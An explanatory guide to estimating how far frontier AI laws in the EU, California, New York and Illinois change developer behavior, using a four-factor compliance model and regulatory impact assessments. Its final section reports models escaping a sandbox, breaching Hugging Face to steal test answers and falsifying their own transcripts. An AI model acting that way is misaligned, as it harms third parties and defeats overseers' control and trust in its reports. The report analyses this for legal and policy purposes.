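# How to estimate whether an AI rule will change what developers do

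## What it means for a rule to change behavior

AI regulation is the law governing how companies build, release and use artificial intelligence. Much of the newest regulation concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which a small number of companies train at very large expense. In the European Union, duties on the developers of these models began to apply in August 2025. California enacted its own law in September 2025, New York in December 2025, and Illinois in July 2026. Lawmakers pass these rules because they expect developers to act differently as a result, and anyone who drafts, supports or opposes one has some estimate, usually unstated, of how much developers' behavior will change.

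The behavioral effect of a rule is the difference between what developers do under it and what they would have done over the same period without it. What they would have done without it is called the baseline, and it may be quite different from what they did the year before. Suppose a developer published no safety tests in 2025, a rule requiring publication starts in 2026, and the developer then publishes. A before-and-after comparison would attribute the change to the rule. But if the developer's largest customers had meanwhile begun to insist on published tests, it would have published anyway, and the rule had no behavioral effect. A before-and-after comparison can also underestimate the effect. If competition would have pushed a developer to halve its testing time, a rule that keeps testing at last year's level has a large effect, even though testing time stays the same.

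### Compliance, cost and harm

People often use three other figures in place of the behavioral effect, and the most tempting is the compliance rate, the share of conduct covered by a rule that complies with it. Suppose a rule orders developers of large models to publish a safety framework, a document setting out how a developer will test for severe risks and what it will do when a model crosses a risk threshold. If the rule covers ten developers and all of them published frameworks years ago, compliance is 100% on the day the rule takes effect, though no developer has changed its conduct. Now suppose instead that none of the ten had a framework and seven write one because of the rule. Compliance is only 70%, but the rule has changed the conduct of seven developers.

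California's law comes close to the case of universal prior compliance on one point, the publication of frameworks. In the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, but complained, without giving figures, that some developers reported too little or too inconsistently. New York's legislators repeated the finding almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that gave that state's law its present form. The admission is fairly credible because sponsors have good reason to play up the need for a bill. If every large developer in California now publishes a framework, that is weak evidence that the law changed anything, and an analyst would do better to look at what the reports contain.

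A rule's cost to firms is also a misleading measure of how much it changes their behavior. A developer that already runs every required test may still pay lawyers for months to restate its procedures in the statute's terms. New York will bill large developers for a pro rata share of what the state spends administering its law, and so will Illinois under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A company owes that share whether or not it changes any of its releases. Conversely, a ban on a practice that earned little money can end the practice at almost no expense.

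Most lawmakers ultimately want a rule to reduce harm, which is a further step beyond changing behavior. Developers may do exactly what a rule requires without reducing harm, because the required test misses the danger or because the danger comes from companies the rule doesn't cover. For frontier AI, reductions in harm are also hard to observe. The three state laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Events of that size are so rare that a few years without one would not show whether a law was working. An analyst can still estimate the harm avoided, but only by combining the estimated change in behavior with a separate judgment of how much that change reduces harm.

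Which conduct to measure depends partly on the rule's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's law as a way to generate evidence about AI risk for later policy. The law lets companies design their own risk management and gives public bodies the means to verify their claims. On that reading, the conduct to measure is disclosure, and a developer that publishes fuller test results has changed as intended even if it releases the same models on the same dates. Someone who judges the law by whether developers hold back dangerous models will measure different conduct and will probably find a much smaller effect. Both are reasonable to estimate, but nobody can check an estimate that doesn't name the conduct it measures.

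### The chain from legal text to decision

A rule alters a decision only if it covers the conduct, demands something new, wins obedience because it is law, and reaches the decision itself as well as the paperwork. Each condition has a matching share:

- Coverage (C) is the share of the conduct of concern that the rule's text legally reaches.
- The gap (G) is the share of covered conduct that would fall short of the rule's demand in the baseline.
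- Induced compliance (U) is the share of that gap which developers would close because of the rule.
- Substance (S) is the share of induced compliance that alters real decisions and not only documents. The remainder is paper compliance: the developer meets the formal demand and carries on as before.

Multiplied together, they give the behavioral effect:

behavioral effect = C × G × U × S

This is a bookkeeping device and isn't based on a theory of regulation. It is useful mainly because it makes an analyst write down four separate guesses instead of one vague one.

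An invented case shows the arithmetic. A rule requires an outside safety test before the release of a large AI model, and developers release 100 such models in a year. The legal text reaches 80 of the releases, so C is 0.8. Developers would have arranged a test for 48 of those 80 anyway and skipped it for the other 32, so G is 0.4. Because of the rule they now test 16 of the 32, which makes U 0.5. In 60% of those 16 cases someone uses the result to decide something, such as adding a safeguard or postponing the launch, and in the rest the test report goes into a file. S is therefore 0.6, and

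0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.096

The rule changes how developers handle about one release in ten, but the compliance rate in the same case is much higher. Of the 80 covered releases, 48 already met the demand and 16 came into line, so a regulator could truthfully announce 80% compliance. The compliance rate is 1 − G × (1 − U), so when G is zero it is 100% whatever the value of U. This was true for the ten developers who had all published their frameworks beforehand.

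Each factor is a share and cannot exceed 1, so the product cannot exceed the smallest factor. A rule that reaches 5% of releases cannot change more than 5% of them, however large the fines. In the invented case, redrafting the text to reach every release would raise the effect from 0.096 to 0.12, while full compliance with the original text would double it to 0.192. A stricter demand would widen G, because more of the baseline would fall short, but it would cost more to meet and so would tend to lower U. It would therefore be a mistake to change one factor and assume that the others stay the same.

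The factors are also correlated across developers, and this can distort an estimate more than an error in any single factor. Multiplying the factors gives an exact result if each share is measured on the group left by the previous one, but in practice analysts average whatever figures they can find. Suppose the 80 covered releases are split evenly between careful and careless developers. Without the rule, the careful ones would skip the test on 10% of their 40 releases and the careless ones on 70% of theirs, for a total of 4 plus 28, or 32, the same gap as before. If the careful developers close 90% of their gap because of the rule and the careless ones 10%, the simple average is again 0.5, which implies that 16 releases come into line. The actual number is 3.6 plus 2.8, or 6.4. After the discount for substance, the rule changes fewer than four releases in a hundred. The developers most willing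 to obey will often have the least left to change, so estimates based on averages will tend to be too high.

The formula leaves out two kinds of effect. Developers the rule doesn't cover may copy what their larger rivals now do, which adds to the total. A developer that used to do more than the law demands may also drop back to the legal minimum once there is one. The formula can't represent this negative effect because its four shares are all positive. An analyst who suspects either effect should estimate it separately and add or subtract it.

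### The frontier AI rules of the EU, California, New York and Illinois

These four laws are similar enough to compare, but so recent that their effects can still mostly only be estimated. All four identify the models of most concern at least partly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The fine caps in the table come from the legal texts, which for the EU means *Article 101*, the European Commission's consolidated text of that part of the AI Act.

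| Law | Developers with the heaviest duties | Dates | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose AI | Providers of models above 10^25 FLOP, or of models that the Commission designates | Duties from August 2, 2025; enforcement powers from August 2, 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with annual revenue above $500 million | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
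| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | January 1, 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | As in California | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | As in New York |

Secondary accounts of the American penalty caps differ, mostly because lawmakers lowered them over time. New York's law originally allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. California lawmakers also lowered SB 53's maximum, which had been $10 million, according to a State Assembly bill analysis.

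The EU's rules are the broadest. They apply to providers of what the AI Act calls general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do many tasks, including companies outside Europe that place such models on the EU market. As a rough guide, the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give usable information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless their model carries systemic risk.

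The definition that accompanies *Article 55* describes systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market, through their reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in this class. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the presumption is wrong. Providers of models in this class must also evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make them misbehave); assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the models against theft and misuse.

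The GPAI Code of Practice sets out specific measures for meeting those general duties. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to persuade the European Commission that its own means of compliance are adequate. The Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it. This is evidence about compliance, but it doesn't settle G or U, since signatories may have worked that way already. Providers of models that reached the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

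For the first year, the Commission's AI Office had no power to enforce the rules. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, ask a provider to withdraw a model from the market, according to a client note from the law firm Wilson Sonsini. It can also fine a provider that breaches the rules intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so a provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

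California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is much narrower. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a short transparency report with each new model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Most of the other requirements apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk that covers, among other things, how they set capability thresholds, use outside evaluators, secure unreleased models and manage risk from models in internal use. They must also summarize their risk assessments in each transparency report and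 send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers.

The violations SB 53 penalizes include a developer's failure to comply with its own framework. This makes SB 53 largely a management-based rule, which requires a firm to write and follow its own risk plan but does not prescribe specific measures. The developer therefore sets part of what the rule requires. A vague plan is easy to follow, so an analyst estimating G has to guess how exacting a plan each company will write.

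New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely follows California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 with a memorandum objecting that its broad obligations were not specific enough, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Some differences remain. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and their frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement, with a separate penalty of $1,000 for each day they fail to file. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the act and can add rules, including reporting requirements, so developers' obligations in New York may grow without a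 new statute.

Illinois uses the same thresholds and the 72-hour deadline. Governor JB Pritzker signed its act on July 6, 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). According to the Daily Herald, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. Their support is ambiguous evidence about its likely effect, because a company might back a law that requires nothing new, or one that would hold competitors to a standard the company already meets. Illinois adds a compulsory annual audit by an independent third party with no financial interest in the developer. The auditor sees unredacted documents, describes any material departures from the act's requirements and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Failure to commission the audit is a violation,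 under the same caps of $1 million and $3 million.

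## How official impact assessments handle compliance

Before adopting a major rule, many governments publish a regulatory impact assessment, which analyzes the options and their expected costs and benefits. This is usually the best place to start when estimating how a rule will change behavior. The officials who write these assessments can find out things that outsiders often can't, such as how many firms a rule covers and what each required task costs. They tend to spend much less effort on estimating how many firms will comply, and many officials assume that all of them will.

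### The steps of an assessment

Officials first describe what harm is occurring and why markets and existing law don't prevent it. Then they list options, including doing nothing. The European Commission's Better Regulation guidelines organize this work into seven questions, from what the problem is and why the EU should act to how the Commission will monitor and evaluate the result.

The do-nothing option is the baseline, and a rule's estimated effect depends heavily on what officials include in it. In its guidelines for economic analysis, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2024) tells its analysts to include every final rule, even one that has not fully taken effect, and normally to leave out proposed rules. In March 2005 the agency finalized two air pollution rules five days apart. The first also reduced mercury, so analysts of the second, which targeted mercury, could credit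 it with a much smaller effect. By the same logic, an assessment of New York's RAISE Act would include California's SB 53 in its baseline and credit New York only with what its law adds.

Assessments then estimate costs, mostly by multiplying a cost per firm by a number of firms. For a change to its standards for plants that burn hazardous waste, EPA (2026) estimated that 92 existing facilities would each pay about $3,500 in 2027 and $2,400 in each of the following two years. The baseline is full compliance with the standards already in force, so the figures don't account for any facilities that fall short of them.

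Analysts estimate benefits the same way. They estimate how much harm each firm's change would prevent, multiply by the number of firms, and convert the total into money where they can. They don't always do this. When the EPA recently finalized weaker limits for municipal waste combustors than it had proposed in 2024, it made no estimate of the lost health benefits, according to *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations* in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

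The assessment should then estimate the staff and money the regulator will need for enforcement. This step is often thin or missing. Cynthia Giles, who ran EPA's enforcement office from 2009 to 2017, reports in *Next Generation Compliance* (2022) that the agency's guidelines told rule writers to consider the government's own costs, but that the writers almost never did. Her book is the fullest account of how EPA treats compliance. In the last step, officials later compare the rule's results with the forecast.

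### What the guidance tells analysts to assume

US federal agencies take their general instructions from Circular A-4, a document of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The 2003 version is in force. OMB replaced it in 2023, and the new text applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most final rules from January 2025. About six weeks later, in February 2025, OMB withdrew the new text and reinstated the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. OMB's published list of memoranda shows no further change to the circular through June 2026.

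Hay and Xie (2023), in *Circular A-4*, a comparison of the 2003 circular with the 2023 draft, note that under the 2003 version agencies consider the degree of compliance with existing rules when they set the baseline. The 2003 circular doesn't require them to assume full compliance. The 2010 edition of EPA's guidelines, which Giles quotes, told analysts "as a general rule" to assume full compliance with both existing and newly enacted regulations. Analysts could depart from this only with good evidence, and hardly any did.

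EPA's December 2024 guidelines are noticeably better. Under them, analysts should still present a full-compliance scenario, but in most cases they should add others with compliance rates supported by evidence. Those rates should generally come from how the same sector behaved under related rules or, if nobody has regulated the industry before, from similar rules for similar firms. Frontier AI is roughly in the second situation, since the sector's own record is a year or two long.

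Practice seems to be changing more slowly than the guidelines. When EPA (2025) analyzed its decision to postpone deadlines for oil and gas facilities, it cited the new guidelines but assumed full compliance both with and without the postponement. At a 3% discount rate, it estimated that the postponement would save $750 million in compliance costs and lose $170 million worth of natural gas that operators would otherwise have captured and sold. If a fair number of operators would have missed the original deadlines anyway, the postponement saves less money and loses less gas than EPA estimated. Assuming full compliance can therefore exaggerate the effect of repealing a rule as easily as the effect of adopting one.

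### Why the assumption matters

Take a rule that would produce benefits worth 100 if every firm complied. It has fixed costs of 30, which someone pays whatever the compliance rate: the regulator's new office, for example, and the lawyers who tell each firm what the rule means. It also has variable costs of 30, which firms pay only to the extent that they comply. At full compliance,

net benefit = 100 − 30 − 30 = 40

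At 60% compliance, benefits fall to 60 and variable costs to 18, but fixed costs stay where they were:

net benefit = 60 − 30 − 18 = 12

Compliance is down by 40% and the net benefit by 70%. Below about 43% compliance the rule costs more than it is worth.

Partial compliance can change a rule's ratio of benefits to costs. Analysts who assume full compliance argue that costs and benefits fall together, but this requires all costs to be variable and the firms that disobey to be a random sample of all firms, which they rarely are. Suppose a rule would bring 100 in benefits and 60 in costs at full compliance, and half the costs are fixed. If a random 60% of firms comply, benefits fall to 60 and costs to 48, so the net benefit is 12 and the ratio drops from 1.67 to 1.25. If all the costs were variable, the net benefit would be 24 and the ratio would stay at 1.67. Now suppose the 40% that don't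 comply are the most dangerous firms and account for 70 of the 100 in benefits. Benefits are then 30 and costs 48, a net loss of 18. If they are instead the firms for which compliance is most expensive, and account for 25 of the 30 in variable costs, the net benefit is 25. EPA's 2024 guidelines also note that noncompliance concentrated where costs are high can change the sign of a rule's net benefits.

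Assuming full compliance in an estimate of behavioral effect means setting induced compliance (U) at 1. Analysts also normally count the whole benefit of each compliant firm, which sets substance (S) at 1 and leaves only coverage (C) and the gap (G). In the invented testing rule of the previous section, C × G is 0.32, while the product of all four factors is 0.096. An official forecast would therefore overstate the change in conduct by a factor of more than three, even with perfect figures for coverage and the baseline.

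In US environmental law, the assumption of full compliance is very far from reality. Giles reports serious noncompliance rates of 25% or more for most rules, and of 50% to 70% or higher among large facilities for many rules with big health consequences. As a former head of enforcement, she may have seen mostly offenders, but some of the evidence comes from random inspections, which avoid that bias. These found nearly half of ethylene oxide manufacturers in violation of the Clean Air Act, according to Daniel Ho and Colleen Honigsberg, two Stanford professors who reviewed her argument (Ho and Honigsberg, in *Constructing Environmental Compliance*). They add that the figure is about 15 years old, because the agency so seldom inspects at random. These percentages shouldn't be used directly in an estimate for AI developers, who are few, rich and closely watched, but they are good evidence against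 assuming 100% compliance without an argument.

Assuming full compliance also distorts how officials write rules, which is Giles's main complaint. Suppose the rule in the example also required an outside audit that costs 2. If everyone would comply anyway, the audit only reduces the net benefit from 40 to 38, and a cost-conscious official will remove it. But if compliance would really have been 60% and the audit raises it to 80%, the net benefit rises from 12 to 24. Among the provisions of the frontier AI laws, Illinois's annual audit is the most vulnerable to being undervalued in this way. The same assumption makes exemptions look better than they are, because they cut industry's estimated costs while the assumed benefits stay fixed, even though in practice they give firms more ways to avoid the rule.

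Ho and Honigsberg think the assumption also leaves enforcement underfunded, since an agency that expects compliance has little reason to pay for checks. They cite an audit in which 12% of public water systems had misreported their data. EPA and state officials had given little priority to looking for false records because they didn't think falsification was widespread.

### Why a lower rate is not enough

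EPA once assumed a lower compliance rate, for its 2008 rule requiring renovators who work around lead paint to get training and follow safe working methods. Its analysts assumed that 75% would comply, based on construction firms' record under workplace safety rules. Giles thinks this was probably too high because people had quite different motives for obeying the two similar-looking rules, a problem that applies well beyond paint. Construction workers who follow safety rules protect themselves, while renovators who contain lead dust protect the family that will live there afterward.

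The same analysis estimated that enforcement would need 16 staff for the whole country, to oversee about 320,000 renovators doing some 18 million jobs a year. EPA has since carried out about 1,100 lead paint inspections a year, a pace that would reach each renovator about once every 290 years. The staffing estimate alone should have raised doubts about the 75% figure.

Giles would let agencies keep assuming 100% compliance if they build enough monitoring, reporting and automatic consequences into a rule to make compliance the easiest course. Her model is EPA's Acid Rain Program, where power plants had to monitor emissions continuously and violations cost more than compliance did. Compliance was above 99%. She argues that entering 75% instead would change the arithmetic without improving the rule. She also doubts that a single rate means much, because a quarter of training companies issuing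 fake certificates is a much bigger problem than a quarter of renovators occasionally failing to wet a plastic sheet.

The second objection is right, and estimating each duty separately would address it. The first is good advice for someone drafting a rule, but it doesn't help someone predict what a finished text will do. That prediction requires a number, and the honest way to give one is as a range, with an explanation of where it came from.

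Analysts who drop the official assumption of full compliance from the baseline but keep it in the forecast can count the same gain in compliance more than once. EPA's 2024 guidelines warn that this can happen across a series of rules for the same industry. Suppose 60% of firms already run a test that a new rule requires. The rule's analysts claim credit for the other 40%. Few of those firms change, so the next rule's analysts find about 60% again and claim the same 40%. The EU, California, New York and Illinois now place overlapping duties on much the same group of frontier developers, so anyone adding up estimates for the four could easily make this error.

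### How accurate cost forecasts have been

If assessments overstate compliance, they should also overstate total costs, since firms that don't comply avoid the cost of complying. Retrospective evidence suggests they do. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared cost forecasts for 28 rules with later measurements of their actual costs. The forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for only 3.

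The study's most useful finding is that errors in total cost came largely from the quantities. Officials overestimated how much the rules would change, partly because they had misjudged the baseline and partly because compliance was incomplete. For the EPA and workplace safety rules in the sample, forecasts of cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollutant, were often accurate, and when they were wrong they were too low about as often as too high. Rules based on economic incentives were an exception, because firms found cheaper methods than anyone had predicted and unit costs were consistently below the forecast. In 2006, Harrington examined a larger sample and found that officials had tended to overestimate both costs and benefits, without a clear bias in the ratio between them.

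An overestimate of total cost is therefore weak evidence that industry exaggerated or that compliance was cheap, because firms may have done less than the assessment assumed. An analyst can reasonably use an assessment's unit costs to help judge how attractive disobeying would be, but should estimate the quantities from scratch.

### The Table of Eleven

In the 1990s, the Dutch Ministry of Justice developed a tool for estimating compliance, a step that most assessments skip. The tool, called the Table of Eleven and based on work by the social scientist Dick Ruimschotel, lists eleven reasons why people obey or break a rule. Five concern spontaneous compliance (what people would do without inspections), four concern inspection, and two concern sanctions.

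| Group | Factor | What the analyst needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous compliance | Knowledge of the rule | Do firms know the rule and understand what it demands? |
| | Costs and benefits | What do they gain or lose by obeying, apart from penalties? |
| | Acceptance | Do they think the rule is reasonable? |
| | Respect for authority | Do they generally obey the government? |
| | Informal control | Would customers, colleagues or competitors disapprove of a violation? |
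| Inspection | Risk of a report | How likely is it that someone will tip off the authorities? |
| | Risk of inspection | How likely is it that the regulator will check? |
| | Risk of detection | If it checks, how likely is it to find the violation? |
| | Selectivity | Does it check violators more often than others? |
| Sanction | Risk of a sanction | If it finds a violation, how likely is it to punish it? |
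| | Severity | How bad is the punishment, including lost reputation? |

A simple way to use the table is to score each factor from −2 (a strong push toward violation) to +2 (a strong push toward compliance) and write down the evidence beside each score. Firms that differ a lot should get separate scores. Adding the scores up would be a mistake, because several of the enforcement factors depend on one another and a weak one can cancel the others. If a regulator checks 10% of firms, finds half of the violations it looks for and punishes 40% of those, a violator faces a 2% chance of punishment, and a larger fine does little to raise that chance. The later section on incentives covers how strongly firms respond to odds like these.

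The analyst then uses the scores to help estimate U. Suppose 20 firms would fall short of a rule in the baseline. From the first five factors, the analyst judges that 8 would comply once the rule was law, because they respect the law or because their customers would expect it. The risk of inspection and punishment would lead 3 of the other 12 to comply. U is therefore 11 out of 20, or 0.55. The 20 don't include firms that already do what the rule requires, because G leaves them out.

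Such judgments are hard to check because people lie about breaking rules. When Henk Elffers, Peter van der Heijden and Merlijn Hezemans tested the Table of Eleven on two Dutch regulatory laws in 2003, they used a survey technique called randomized response, which lets people admit a violation without incriminating themselves. In a common version, each respondent secretly rolls two dice before answering. Those who roll a total of 2, 3 or 4 answer yes whatever the truth, those who roll 11 or 12 answer no, and everyone else answers honestly. Nobody can tell whether a particular yes is an admission, but the researchers know the odds of each roll, so they can estimate the total number of violators. Among 600 people, about 100 will have to say yes, 50 will have to say no and 450 will answer honestly. If 190 say yes, about 90 of the 450 honest answers were admissions, and the violation rate is about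 20%.

The dice that provide this protection also add random variation to every answer, so the method needs a large sample. It can show which of the eleven factors correlate with rule-breaking among hundreds of people, but not among the handful of companies that train frontier models. For those companies, the table is a checklist without a formula. A later section applies it to three frontier duties.

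### The EU's assessment of the AI Act

The European Commission published its impact assessment of the AI Act in April 2021, alongside the proposal. It compared a voluntary labeling scheme, separate rules for each sector, binding rules for high-risk uses only, binding rules for high-risk uses with voluntary codes of conduct for everything else, and binding rules for all AI. The Commission chose the fourth option. It expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to count as high-risk. For a typical high-risk system costing about €170,000, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Companies using such a system would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. Each member state would need 1 to 25 full-time staff to supervise the rules, which is a wide range for a factor that matters so much to U.

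The public argument that followed was about costs, but the underlying disagreement was over coverage and the baseline. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, calculated in 2021 that the act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. It relied on an estimate that compliance could add 17% to the cost of an AI system, which came from the study that the Centre for European Policy Studies had led for the Commission. The study's researchers objected that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that did none of the required things already. In the terms used here, the critics had set both C and G close to 1. A company that already kept records and tested its system would pay much less, and the act would change its behavior much less.

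The study also estimates large fixed costs. A company without a quality management system would pay between €193,000 and €330,000 to set one up, and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. For a small developer with one product, this could easily be the largest compliance cost and a strong reason to leave the high-risk market or to argue that its product isn't high-risk.

The Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act helps little with frontier models, because the proposal it accompanied contained no separate duties for general-purpose AI (GPAI). The assessment has no baseline, cost estimate or compliance estimate for those duties. The member states added GPAI provisions to their negotiating position in December 2022, the European Parliament wrote its own in June 2023, and the two agreed on the current rules that December, including the extra duties for models with systemic risk. Under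 a 2016 agreement between the EU institutions, Parliament and the Council assess the impact of their own substantial amendments when they consider it appropriate, so a late addition can become law without the analysis the original proposal received. An analyst estimating the effect of the GPAI duties has to start from the legal text and from what developers were already doing.

### California's assessment of its automated decision rules

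California requires a standardized impact assessment for any major regulation, one with an economic impact above $50 million. In 2024 the California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's consumer privacy law, published one for a package of rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decision-making technology. The agency estimated that the rules would directly cost California businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year. The California Chamber of Commerce said this was too low. Others, including a member of the agency's board, objected that the rules were too broad.

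In 2025 the agency narrowed the rules and reduced its first-year cost estimate to about $1.2 billion. The draft had covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, which could include a lot of ordinary software. The final version covers technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The agency also dropped behavioral advertising from the automated decision rules. State officials approved the package in September 2025, and businesses that use the technology for significant decisions, such as hiring or lending, have until January 2027 to comply with the automated decision rules.

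Most of the drop from $3.5 billion to $1.2 billion came from changes to the rule, not from correcting a bad forecast. The revised rule covers fewer systems, so businesses have less to spend on compliance and there is less conduct for the rule to change. The new definition may shrink the effect further in a way that a cost total doesn't capture, because a company can now avoid coverage by giving a human reviewer a real say in each decision. If the reviewer exercises judgment, the rule has changed how the company makes decisions, even though the figures would list the company as uncovered. If the reviewer approves whatever the software recommends, the rule still applies to the company, but whether the company changes what it does depends on whether anyone checks.

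## Reading the rule: who is covered and which decisions must change

Coverage (C) is usually the easiest of the four factors to estimate, because most of the evidence is in the text of the rule. But it is easy to overestimate, because summaries of a law describe its subject, such as incident reporting or safety testing, while the text may cover only a small part of it. An analyst can avoid this error by listing the company decisions that each duty in the rule could change.

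### From legal text to decisions

For each duty, the analyst answers five questions:

1. Who owes the duty?
2. What event triggers it?
3. What must the company do, and by when?
4. How much of the standard does the company write for itself?
5. Which exceptions apply, including any inside the definitions?

The analyst then names the decision the company would have to make differently. For a frontier developer, this is usually a decision to start training a model, use it internally, release it, report a problem, or delay one of these steps. If the analyst can't name one, the duty will probably produce only documents.

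The table applies the procedure to the main duties in the enacted text of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025).

| Duty | Who owes it | Trigger | What the company settles for itself | Decision the duty could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | Being a large frontier developer | Risk thresholds, tests and safeguards | Release or extensive internal use, if the framework sets conditions for them |
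| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers, with a fuller version from large ones | Release of a new or substantially modified model | When a modification is substantial | What to disclose at launch |
| Send the state summaries of internal-use risk | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the company sets | Whether and how thoroughly to assess the risk | What to tell the state about unreleased models |
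| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Discovery of an incident | Whether the event fits the definition | Whether to tell the state |

None of these duties forbids a developer from training or releasing a model. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* agrees and adds that the law has no independent audit mandate. SB 53 can delay a release only through the developer's own framework. If a company promises in its framework to hold back any model that crosses a certain threshold, breaking that promise violates the law. But the company chooses what to promise and can change it, as long as it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

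A dispute in February 2026 showed how much room for interpretation this leaves. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex at that risk level without the safeguards. OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the report it released with the model. For a duty like this, the analyst has to read each company's framework as if it were part of the statute, and treat any ambiguity as a likely reduction in C.

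Definitions often contain exceptions. Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A developer can therefore give a model to outside testers for months without having to publish a transparency report. An act can also define the same term in two ways. For SB 53's whistleblower protections, California's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a critical safety incident to include theft of any foundation model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that damages property. The duty to report incidents covers theft of weights only if it involves a frontier model and causes death or bodily injury.

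### Why SB 53 did not reach the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. It ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetches software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's network until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to steal the answers to the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. About 700 agents took part in the attack. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released.

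Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the breach has to fit one of them:

- **Weight theft.** Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results. The public accounts describe stolen credentials and test answers, and no injuries.
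- **Catastrophic harm.** A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the events the law has in mind, but this breach came nowhere near the law's minimum of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.
- **Loss of control.** A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results. OpenAI did lose control of its models in the ordinary sense, but nobody was hurt.
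- **Deception.** A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk."

Only the deception category can apply without physical or catastrophic harm, so the case for mandatory reporting depends on it. Arnold and Llerena (2026), two staff members of the Institute for Law & AI, found all of the category's elements uncertain in their commentary *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The agents might have deceived OpenAI, or they might simply have used every means available to solve the task. It later came out that some agents had successfully falsified their own transcripts, which strengthens the case for deception.

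On the second element, the law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behavior itself, so KQED's report that it "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running is too broad. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking in a closed environment and, as far as Arnold and Llerena know, wasn't meant to involve an attack on a real company. A developer can't rely on the exclusion just because it was running a test.

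The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena argue that an incident with no injuries and limited financial damage is far from mass casualties, and that almost any gain in a model's abilities increases risk somewhat. But hundreds of agents escaping and cooperating in an attack could also be read as a warning of catastrophe. Both readings are plausible, and the developer makes the first judgment, within 15 days of discovering the incident. A company that doesn't want to report can make a respectable legal argument for the narrow reading.

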